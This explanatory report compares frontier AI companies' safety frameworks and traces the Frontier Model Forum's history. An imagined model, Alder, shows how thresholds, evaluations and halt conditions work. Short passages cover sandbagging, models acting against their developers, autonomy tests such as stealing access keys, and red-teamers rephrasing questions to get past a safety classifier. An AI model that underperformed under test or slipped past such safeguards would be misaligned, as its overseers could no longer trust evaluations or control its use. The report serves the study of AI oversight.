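# Frontier AI companies' risk management frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum

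## What a frontier AI framework contains and what it means for frameworks to converge

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models describes how it will look for severe risks in those models, what safeguards it will apply, and when it will hold a model back. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of the twelve companies are large American developers, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests frontier models, also lists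 Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023 (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026). Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance on writing and applying frameworks, and its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists standardised evaluation protocols and reporting requirements among its aims.

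Whether a dozen separately written frameworks amount to a common set of safety requirements depends on what they contain and how one defines similarity.

### Why a few risks get separate treatment

A company can fix a chatbot that gives poor tax advice after users complain, but this approach fails when the harm is over before anyone has seen a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of the risks for which frameworks are most useful: the model adds to the danger already posed by search engines and other existing tools; the harm could be severe and large in scale; there is a credible path to the harm, even if an unlikely one; and the effects could be immediate or irreversible.

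Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a similar list but adds the condition that testers can measure the capability. OpenAI puts dangers that do not meet all its conditions, including nuclear and radiological weapons, on a separate list for further research.

Developers agree less on how much harm counts as "severe". OpenAI sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Forum refers to tens of billions of dollars but notes that developers share no standard figure. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, gives no figure and refers to harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

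The companies concentrate on a few dangers. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. Many also cover models that act against their developers' intentions, or that automate AI research and so bring the other dangers sooner.

### The usual sequence, followed through one imagined model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists the parts of a framework as risk identification, thresholds, assessments, mitigation and governance. A company would work through these parts in a sequence of about seven steps. A fictional model, Alder, can show how the steps connect. Its developer is also fictional, and every figure given for Alder is invented.

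The work begins with a threat model, a description of how a model could lead to severe harm. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work back to what a model might contribute, or start from what a model can do and work forward to the harm that could follow. The Frontier Model Forum thinks good threat modelling usually combines the two, and lists expert surveys, tabletop exercises and forecasts among the tools. Alder's developer starts from an attack with a known pathogen by one person who has an undergraduate degree in biology. After interviewing laboratory scientists, its analysts conclude that most such people would fail in the laboratory because they could not work out why a procedure had gone wrong. A model that could troubleshoot procedures for them would remove the main obstacle.

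The company uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, a description of what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards become necessary. Alder's developer borrows OpenAI's wording for the High level in biology and chemistry: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known threat, relative to the tools available in 2021. The 2021 baseline matters because uplift, the improvement a model makes in someone's ability to do harm, can only be measured against what the person could have used instead.

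A threshold of this kind is also only a proxy for risk, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged. The actual risk would also depend on how many people want to carry out an attack and how well society could respond. Developers have no records comparable to the component failure data that nuclear engineers use to estimate probabilities.

The next step is the capability evaluation, which tests whether the model has reached the threshold or is near it. Companies may test during training as well as before release. A low score is hard to interpret, since the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Developers have sometimes done this work of bringing out abilities, called elicitation, badly. In October 2024, reviewing its first year with a framework, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including letting the model reason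 in writing before it answers and taking the best of several attempts. The admission is still on its page of past versions (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. A model may also perform differently under test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's approach in version 2 of its framework is to find a method that overcomes this problem or else assume a cautious upper bound. In December 2025, METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks commit to full elicitation.

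Alder at first refuses a third of the test questions. The testers switch to a copy without the training that produces refusals and give it time to reason, and its score on laboratory problems rises from 40 to 70 per cent. They then run a trial with a harmless stand-in organism, in which 30 of 100 novices working with Alder complete the procedure, compared with 10 of 100 who have only the tools of 2021.

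Someone has to decide whether a gap of 20 in 100 is "meaningful", because the word is too vague to settle it. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the risk that other developers' models impose anyway. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its process.

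These people often have to act on an unclear result. In August 2026, OpenAI had evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, a model it had not yet released, but could conclude only that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The decision is easier for Alder's developer, because its safety committee considers 20 in 100 enough and the chief executive agrees.

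Two kinds of safeguards then follow. Security measures protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Deployment safeguards limit what ordinary users can get out of the model. Anthropic's current measures against biological misuse include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous exchanges), exemptions for vetted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the defences. For a model at the High level in biology, OpenAI's version 2 calls for security controls and for safeguards against misuse before external release.

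The company then has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which amounts to a further threshold for the remaining risk. Frameworks usually word this threshold loosely. In phrases the Frontier Model Forum collected in 2025, OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon's is whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Alder's developer restricts the weights to a few staff, adds a classifier and hires outside testers. Within nine days, the testers find a way to phrase questions that gets past the classifier.

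The halt condition, which states when the company will stop deploying or developing a model, now applies. Alder stays inside the company for two months while engineers retrain the classifier and the testers try again. Halting deployment is a milder step than halting development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight, and these conditions vary in strength. Under OpenAI's version 2, if a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Anthropic's commitment in version 3.4 is more conditional. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate its own research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong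 argument that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations.

The last step is revision, which happens often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes are small and practical. After finishing one round of evaluations three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. Other changes alter the structure. Google DeepMind added a new kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in April 2026, and in August OpenAI was rewriting its framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Alder's developer, which found its trial with novices slow and expensive, adds a cheaper first test to its next version. Any comparison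 between two companies' frameworks therefore applies only to particular versions and can go out of date within months.

### System cards, laws and standards

Frameworks are easy to confuse with system cards. A voluntary framework contains general rules that a company has chosen for itself and can change, while a system card reports the tests the company ran on one model and their results. A critique from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that version 2 contains very little about the evaluations themselves, so anyone checking the company's work has to look for them in the system cards.

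A law binds developers whether or not they agree to it. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, 2026). Some companies meet such duties with a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026), for example, published its Frontier Governance Framework in May alongside its voluntary one. A technical standard is a specification agreed on by many organisations, usually through a standards body, and precise enough for an outsider to check compliance with it. In October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, still described best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards".

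### Four senses of convergence

The Forum wants companies to apply their frameworks in similar ways so that outsiders can compare one company's assurances with another's. Introducing its series of technical reports in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum saw growing consensus about the high-level structure of frameworks and "significant variation" in how companies implement them. These two observations are compatible, because frameworks can converge in at least four senses:

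- Subjects: companies cover the same dangers, such as biological weapons.
- Thresholds: companies set equivalent thresholds, so that a model which crosses one company's would cross another's.
- Responses: companies commit themselves to the same safeguards, or the same halt, once a model reaches a threshold.
- Conduct: when a model does reach a threshold, companies act alike.

Agreement on which risks to cover is the easiest kind to reach and the least informative. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that all its members' frameworks included risks from at least two of three areas (CBRN, cyber, and autonomous behaviour). Two companies' frameworks could fit that description with only one area in common.

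Companies whose frameworks cover the same subjects may still differ in their thresholds, the responses that follow and their conduct, as the Alder example can show. Suppose a second company also covers biological weapons, and even uses the same phrase about meaningful assistance to novices, but compares a model with the tools available today. When it repeats the trial, 30 of 100 novices again succeed with Alder, but 28 of 100 succeed with a rival model that anyone can download. The uplift is therefore 2 in 100, where the first company found 20. The second company concludes that Alder has not reached its threshold and releases the model with no extra safeguards.

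Companies use different baselines. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework uses 2021. According to the Forum's 2025 survey, Anthropic then used a fixed baseline of 2023 for its initial assessments, Microsoft compared with currently available tools, including open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and Meta counted other frontier models among the existing tools. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals continue with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline takes account of what attackers can already get, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows large. The difference complicates convergence, because two thresholds that were equivalent in 2023, one fixed and one moving, would diverge as better models became available, even if the text of both frameworks stayed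 the same.

Even if two companies' frameworks used identical wording and the same baseline, their tests could still differ. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (2024) observed that evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology". A model might therefore pass one company's tests and fail another's.

Companies can plan different responses even when their thresholds are similar. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a level for models that could help skilled people create new biological weapons, though their definitions only partly overlap. At that level, version 2 of OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses,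 and to share policy recommendations with governments. Anthropic also describes a stricter standard, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get through, but presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry that the company "cannot commit to following" alone.

Conduct is the hardest of the four to judge from the frameworks, because they leave room for discretion. Under version 2, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly capable system without comparable protection, provided that it makes the change public and confirms that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise. Two companies with that same clause could act differently because they judged their rivals differently. Conversely, companies with quite different thresholds might put much the same classifiers on questions about pathogens, and their conduct would then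 have converged while their frameworks had not. Evidence about conduct has to come from system cards, releases and delays, and what companies disclose when something has gone wrong.

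## 2023 to May 2024: the first three frameworks and the founding of the Forum

In 2023, developers could not predict which abilities a larger model would have. In a statement for the British AI Safety Summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new model might develop the ability to fire a rocket boost. Some people wanted a moratorium on AI development, while others thought it too early to worry. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that the decision to continue should depend on tests of what a model could do. A company would stop only if the tests revealed dangerous abilities and its protections were not already strong enough.

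### METR's proposal

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sets out the idea. An RSP states what level of model ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until those protections improve.

METR's main example was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would need to prevent users from getting that help and thieves from taking the weights. If it could not prevent this misuse by users, it should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If the weights were vulnerable to theft, it should protect them as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security was good enough. For some abilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought that adequate protection might require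 scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict, in which case a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought the danger remote, because each group could expect the tests to prove it right. METR acknowledged that this argument assumes the tests are accurate. It described the science as very new and was not sure anyone could build tests that gave early warning without constant false alarms.

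A forum post from October 2023, *RSPs are pauses done right*, defended RSPs against calls for a general pause. It argued that pause advocates had no coherent policy, whereas RSPs were a concrete proposal and a necessary first step.

METR's five components of a good policy (limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability) largely match the parts of a framework described earlier. Under accountability, METR wanted outsiders to be able to check compliance, and it wanted companies to avoid rushed or opaque changes to their policies.

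### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic released version 1.0 of its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its explanation. ARC Evals had advised on the policy, and Anthropic credited the organisation with the idea.

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are still too weak or unreliable to add much risk. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic did not yet define ASL-4, but promised to do so before training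 any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic left other companies' language models out of the baseline for ASL-3 to avoid a race to the bottom. It argued that a dangerous model from one company does not make a dangerous model from another acceptable. Excluding those models directly addresses the problem of risk creep.

To measure autonomy, testers would give the model tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, such as setting up a fake version of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half the tasks. The document's five tasks were placeholders that Anthropic expected to change. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for misuse, and it acknowledged disagreements about which threats mattered and how large an increase in risk was meaningful.

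Anthropic planned to run its tests every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute measures training effort, counting better methods as extra computing power. The tests were supposed to trigger while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the danger point. A model that narrowly missed the trigger in one round could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that point.

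What followed depended on how far the model had gone:

- If a test triggered and the ASL-3 security measures were already in place, training could continue once Anthropic had activated them.
- If the measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate.
- If the investigation showed that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write new tests, but it had to update the policy before it resumed training.
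- If the model was close to the danger point, training would stay paused until the next level had a definition and its security measures were in place.
- If the model had already passed that point, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

Anthropic could deploy the protected model only if world-class experts attacked it, probably for many dozens of hours on each subject, and failed to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It later called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced version 1.0 with a revised policy.

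### OpenAI's four grades

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a different design, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Instead of giving a model an overall level, the company would grade it low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Persuasion had no counterpart among Anthropic's thresholds. A model would be critical in that category if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest.

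For CBRN weapons, for example, a model was graded low if it was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and medium if it gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. It was graded high if such help would enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create one, and critical if it would enable anyone to do so. A model could also reach either of the two upper grades by helping experts develop new threats, or reach critical by carrying out the whole process of making a weapon once connected to laboratory equipment.

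Each category had two grades, one before safeguards and one after. For the first, testers would use versions of the model without safeguards, including some with extra training for the particular misuse, to find the worst it could do. They would then run the same tests with the safeguards in place. OpenAI based three rules on the results:

- A grade of high before safeguards, or a forecast of one, meant that the company had to harden its security against theft.
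- OpenAI could deploy a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or lower.
- It could develop a model further only if its grade after safeguards was high or lower. Work to make the model safer could go on regardless.

Anthropic had listed many of the measures an ASL-3 model would need, while OpenAI specified the result and left the means open. OpenAI might train the model to refuse, remove material from its training data, or restrict access to trusted users. An advantage of this approach is that a safeguard counts only if it lowers the model's grade. But the rule depends on how good the tests of the model with its safeguards in place are, and the evaluations in the beta were illustrations, with an X in place of most of the numbers.

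OpenAI's leadership would decide on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group, as in version 2, but it could also act without the group. The board could reverse the leadership's decisions. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its evaluations but did not specify how often they would happen, and one worked example made the audit conditional on finding qualified auditors.

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was very happy that the document existed and thought it better than expected, but found it vague in several places and its thresholds for a "critical" grade too high. Those thresholds determined when OpenAI had to halt development. If a model became dangerous to possess while still graded "high", the beta framework would not have stopped OpenAI from making it more capable. Version 2 replaced the beta in April 2025.

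### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024. The company planned to discuss it the following week at the AI summit in Seoul, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. At the summit, a larger group of developers promised frameworks of their own.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research, and the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm in each way. It defined seven of these thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. One was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Another was the ability to significantly speed up research at a leading AI laboratory, for example by tripling the pace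 at which algorithms improve.

Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run. Its framework had five security levels and four deployment levels. The highest deployment level was meant to prevent anyone from accessing the dangerous capability, but how to do this technically was still an open research problem.

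Google had not yet decided which level of protection each capability required, and listed this as future work. It also postponed the question of models that act against people. The document did not name who would decide when a model triggered a test. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, called it exploratory and hoped to have it fully in place by early 2025. They also wanted the response to a warning to reflect the overall balance of benefits and risks, which gave the company more room than a fixed rule would. Version 2.0 followed in February 2025, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

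### The same model under three sets of rules

Alder, the imagined model from earlier, raised the success rate of novices with some biology from 10% to 30%. Suppose each of the three companies had built Alder and judged that this increase crossed its threshold, but did not have its safeguards ready.

Anthropic would have treated Alder as an ASL-3 model. It would have had to stop training until it had ASL-3 security in place and had defined ASL-4, and it could not have released Alder until the expert attackers failed. OpenAI would have graded Alder high for CBRN weapons under its beta framework, because the novices had basic training in biology. It could not have released Alder until safeguards lowered the grade to medium. But if it had secured the weights, it could have kept making Alder more capable, because only a critical grade stopped development.

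Under Google's framework, Alder would have reached the level for helping amateurs with biological threats, and Google would have drawn up a response plan. If tests gave a warning before protections were ready, Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Google aimed to have appropriate security in place before any model reached a critical level, and appropriate safeguards before deploying a model at that level. But the framework did not match protections to capabilities, so it was impossible to tell from it which protections would be appropriate for Alder.

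By May 2024 all three companies covered biological weapons. Their thresholds for helping people with little training were quite close, although each depended on how a word such as "substantially", "meaningfully" or "significantly" was interpreted. Their planned responses differed. Anthropic's wording was the firmest and explicitly committed the company to pausing training. OpenAI had a firm rule for deployment and a more permissive one for development. Google described what it intended to do and kept an alternative to halting.

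The difference in structure also made comparison harder. The commentary *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* pointed out that Google and OpenAI assessed each capability separately, while an AI Safety Level covered the model more broadly. It said standardisation would be nice, but that the approaches differed substantially in philosophy.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum is older than any of these frameworks. Its founders announced it on 26 July 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) lists four aims: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as cancer and climate change. For the first year, the founders planned to concentrate on best practices, research and the secure exchange of information about risks. They wanted to begin with a public library of evaluations and benchmarks.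 The announcement did not mention capability thresholds or halt conditions.

To join, an organisation had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The founders defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model, so the founders must have meant something looser. Membership did not require a published framework, and no company had one at that point.

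The founding companies were to set up a charter, governance and funding, with a working group and an executive board leading the work. An advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds would help with strategy. Chris Meserole became the Forum's first executive director on 25 October 2023 (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023). He had directed the programme on AI and emerging technology at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

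Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* also introduced a fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers. The four companies contributed to it, as did Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The fund was mainly meant to pay for new evaluations and new ways of red-teaming models (probing them for harmful abilities and outputs). It is separate from the Forum's own budget. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, and the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

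The Forum also reported that its members had agreed on a common definition of red-teaming, which makes test results easier to compare. It said they were also developing a process for telling one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to its *Updates*, bringing the membership to six. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published a framework by then. The Forum's *Membership* still listed the same six companies in June 2025. By that time, the Forum asked applicants for evidence that they had the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

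### The objection that companies set their own limits

Critics saw the Forum as an industry regulating itself. Futurism called it mostly symbolic for the time being, because no government could enforce its rules with fines or sanctions. Confino (2023) reported a worry that companies might virtually co-write lax government policies that would benefit them. Fagan, whom he interviewed, thought policymakers were responsible for preventing this.

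The first frameworks partly support the objection. Each company chose its own thresholds and ran most of its own tests. Anthropic could replace a test that had just triggered if it decided the test was too strict, though its board had to approve the change. OpenAI's leadership decided on amendments, which the board could reverse. As thezvi remarked, OpenAI's beta framework relied on people honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

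METR largely accepted the point. On 26 October 2023, after feedback from readers, it edited its proposal to make clear that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. Some readers had also worried that METR seemed to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate, reliable global pause. METR replied that its staff had varying views on this.

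METR argued that companies could adopt voluntary policies quickly and learn from using them. It expected outsiders to compare and criticise the policies, and probably to want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. Regulators could later draw on tested methods and hire people who had used them. This is a reasonable defence of RSPs as a first step, but it depends on someone with authority taking the later steps. METR also hoped that more than one developer would have a "reasonably strong" policy within a few months. OpenAI released its beta in under three months, which fulfilled that hope if the beta was strong enough.

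Limits that a company sets for itself can also put it at a disadvantage against rivals that set none. METR suggested an exception that would let a company continue past its limits if it believed that the risk from others was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic wrote a narrower exception into version 1.0, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe. It would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments, and would publish its reasons as far as possible. OpenAI's beta and Google's first version had no exception for rivals' conduct, but OpenAI added one in version 2.

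## May 2024 to February 2025: the Seoul commitments and the spread to twelve companies

Three companies had published frameworks when the second international summit on AI safety opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024. That day sixteen companies promised to have one by the next summit, which France would host in early 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the sixteen. The others were Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; Zhipu from China; and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

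### What the companies promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight numbered promises. Companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give specific examples. They also promised to describe the safeguards meant to keep risk below the thresholds and the steps they would take if a model reached one. If no safeguards could keep the risk below a threshold, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

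This last promise is close to what METR had proposed in 2023 and firmer than Google's first framework, which allowed the company to respond to a warning in ways other than stopping. But each company could decide how demanding the promise was, because it would set its own thresholds and judge whether its safeguards were good enough, with advice from its government "as appropriate".

Companies could also define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model, as long as it was possible to assess whether the model had crossed it. This allowed thresholds that would be hard to compare across companies. But Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, wrote in the UK government's press release for the day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that thresholds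 "need to be interoperable". Governments at the summit planned to develop proposals on severe risks with companies and researchers before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The commitments apply to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. This is more sensible than the Forum's 2023 definition, which excluded every existing model, but a company whose best model had fallen behind could still argue that none of its models were covered.

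The companies promised to report publicly on how they carried out their commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in judging their models and their compliance, so a company could keep this promise by stating that no outsiders took part.

The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for a company that breaks them and no one assigned to check whether it has. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department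 whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but thought regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw the commitments as a foundation for regulation. He also claimed they established that the major companies "agree on basic safety standards", which can be checked against the frameworks that followed.

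### Who published and who did not

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, about a week before the French summit, and Microsoft's first version dates from the same month. On 7 February the British government added four companies to the list of signatories (MLex, 2025): the chip maker NVIDIA, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of frameworks, includes those of eleven companies, but not NVIDIA's. xAI's was still a draft. NVIDIA had published its framework by March 2025, which brought the total to twelve.

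That left eight of the twenty signatories. In late 2025 METR still listed six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither document among the published frameworks.

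All three Chinese signatories are among the six, as is Mistral, the only signatory from the European Union. The heads of Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had contributed enthusiastic statements to the Seoul press release. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a similar set of domestic safety commitments, including DeepSeek, which is not a Seoul signatory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that the domestic commitments' language on red-teaming and transparency was much like that of the Seoul text.

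GovAI still counted twelve companies with frameworks in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, grades companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted in December that leaders at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were speaking more explicitly about existential risks, but that this had not yet led to quantitative safety plans at any of these firms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last and gave failing grades to Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, even though xAI had published a framework well before then.

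### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had started from abilities that a model might acquire, whereas Meta (2025) started from six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons. It then worked back to "threat scenarios" that could cause them. One of the six outcomes is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario that could lead to this outcome, small groups of such people consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures.

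Meta's criteria for listing an outcome closely resemble the Forum's four features of a suitable risk, but Meta also required that testers be able to simulate a scenario that could lead to the outcome.

A model then fell into one of three levels:

- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would stop development.
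- High: the model would give significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it. Meta would not release the model, and would limit access to a core research team.
- Moderate: the model would give no significant uplift. Meta could release it.

The critical level depends on the word "uniquely", which Meta applied to a model without which the scenario would not occur. Some novices succeeded in the laboratory without Alder, the imagined model from earlier, so Alder would probably not be rated critical. It might well be rated high, in which case Meta could not release it but could continue making it more capable. If a competitor had an equally capable model, neither would be indispensable, so on a literal reading neither could be critical.

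Meta's response to a critical result is also unusual. The company would pause and look for remaining barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found some, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and reassess the model, which could then drop from critical to high. This has some logic, because a model that removes only one of several obstacles has not yet made a catastrophe possible. But it means a model could leave the critical level because Meta changed the framework, without any change to the model itself.

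Meta's framework has no numerical measure of uplift. Meta thought the science of evaluation was too weak to provide one and left the final judgement to senior decision-makers. Below the critical level, they would also weigh a model's benefits against its risks. The boundary between high and moderate mattered more for Meta than for most companies, because Meta planned to keep releasing model weights openly, and no one can recall weights after people have downloaded them.

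A forum post, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, described the cybersecurity thresholds as very high. One of them is a fully automated break-in to a fully updated corporate network that follows best security practice. The post also said that Meta's safeguards, as far as the company had described them, were unpromising. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute called the framework relatively comprehensive but criticized Meta for setting the trigger for safeguards too high and for leaving it unclear who had the authority to decide.

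Meta has since replaced this version with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the changes bear on both criticisms. The test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which is easier to meet than "uniquely enable". Meta also added loss of control as a third area of risk and put a chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk in charge of deployment decisions.

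### Microsoft's four levels and Amazon's critical thresholds

Microsoft stayed much closer to the earlier designs. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities: help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. Microsoft grades each of them low, medium, high or critical, the same four words that OpenAI used in its beta. For CBRN weapons, in the wording that METR reproduces, the grades work roughly as follows:

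- Low: the model gives no information beyond what is already public.
- Medium: it gives some help to an expert, meaning someone with a relevant doctorate, in developing a known threat.
- High: it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel threat, or to a person with, for example, a scientific education working on a known one.
- Critical: it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person working on a known one.

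Alder helps people with biology degrees produce a known pathogen, so Microsoft would grade it high, as OpenAI would have under its beta. The two companies' deployment rules are also similar. Microsoft may deploy models with low or medium risk if they have appropriate safeguards, according to its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme under which companies report how they manage AI risks.

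Microsoft preferred qualitative levels because they gave it flexibility while assessment methods were still immature. It expected to revise the framework significantly. A new edition, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), followed a year later and still centred on tracked capabilities.

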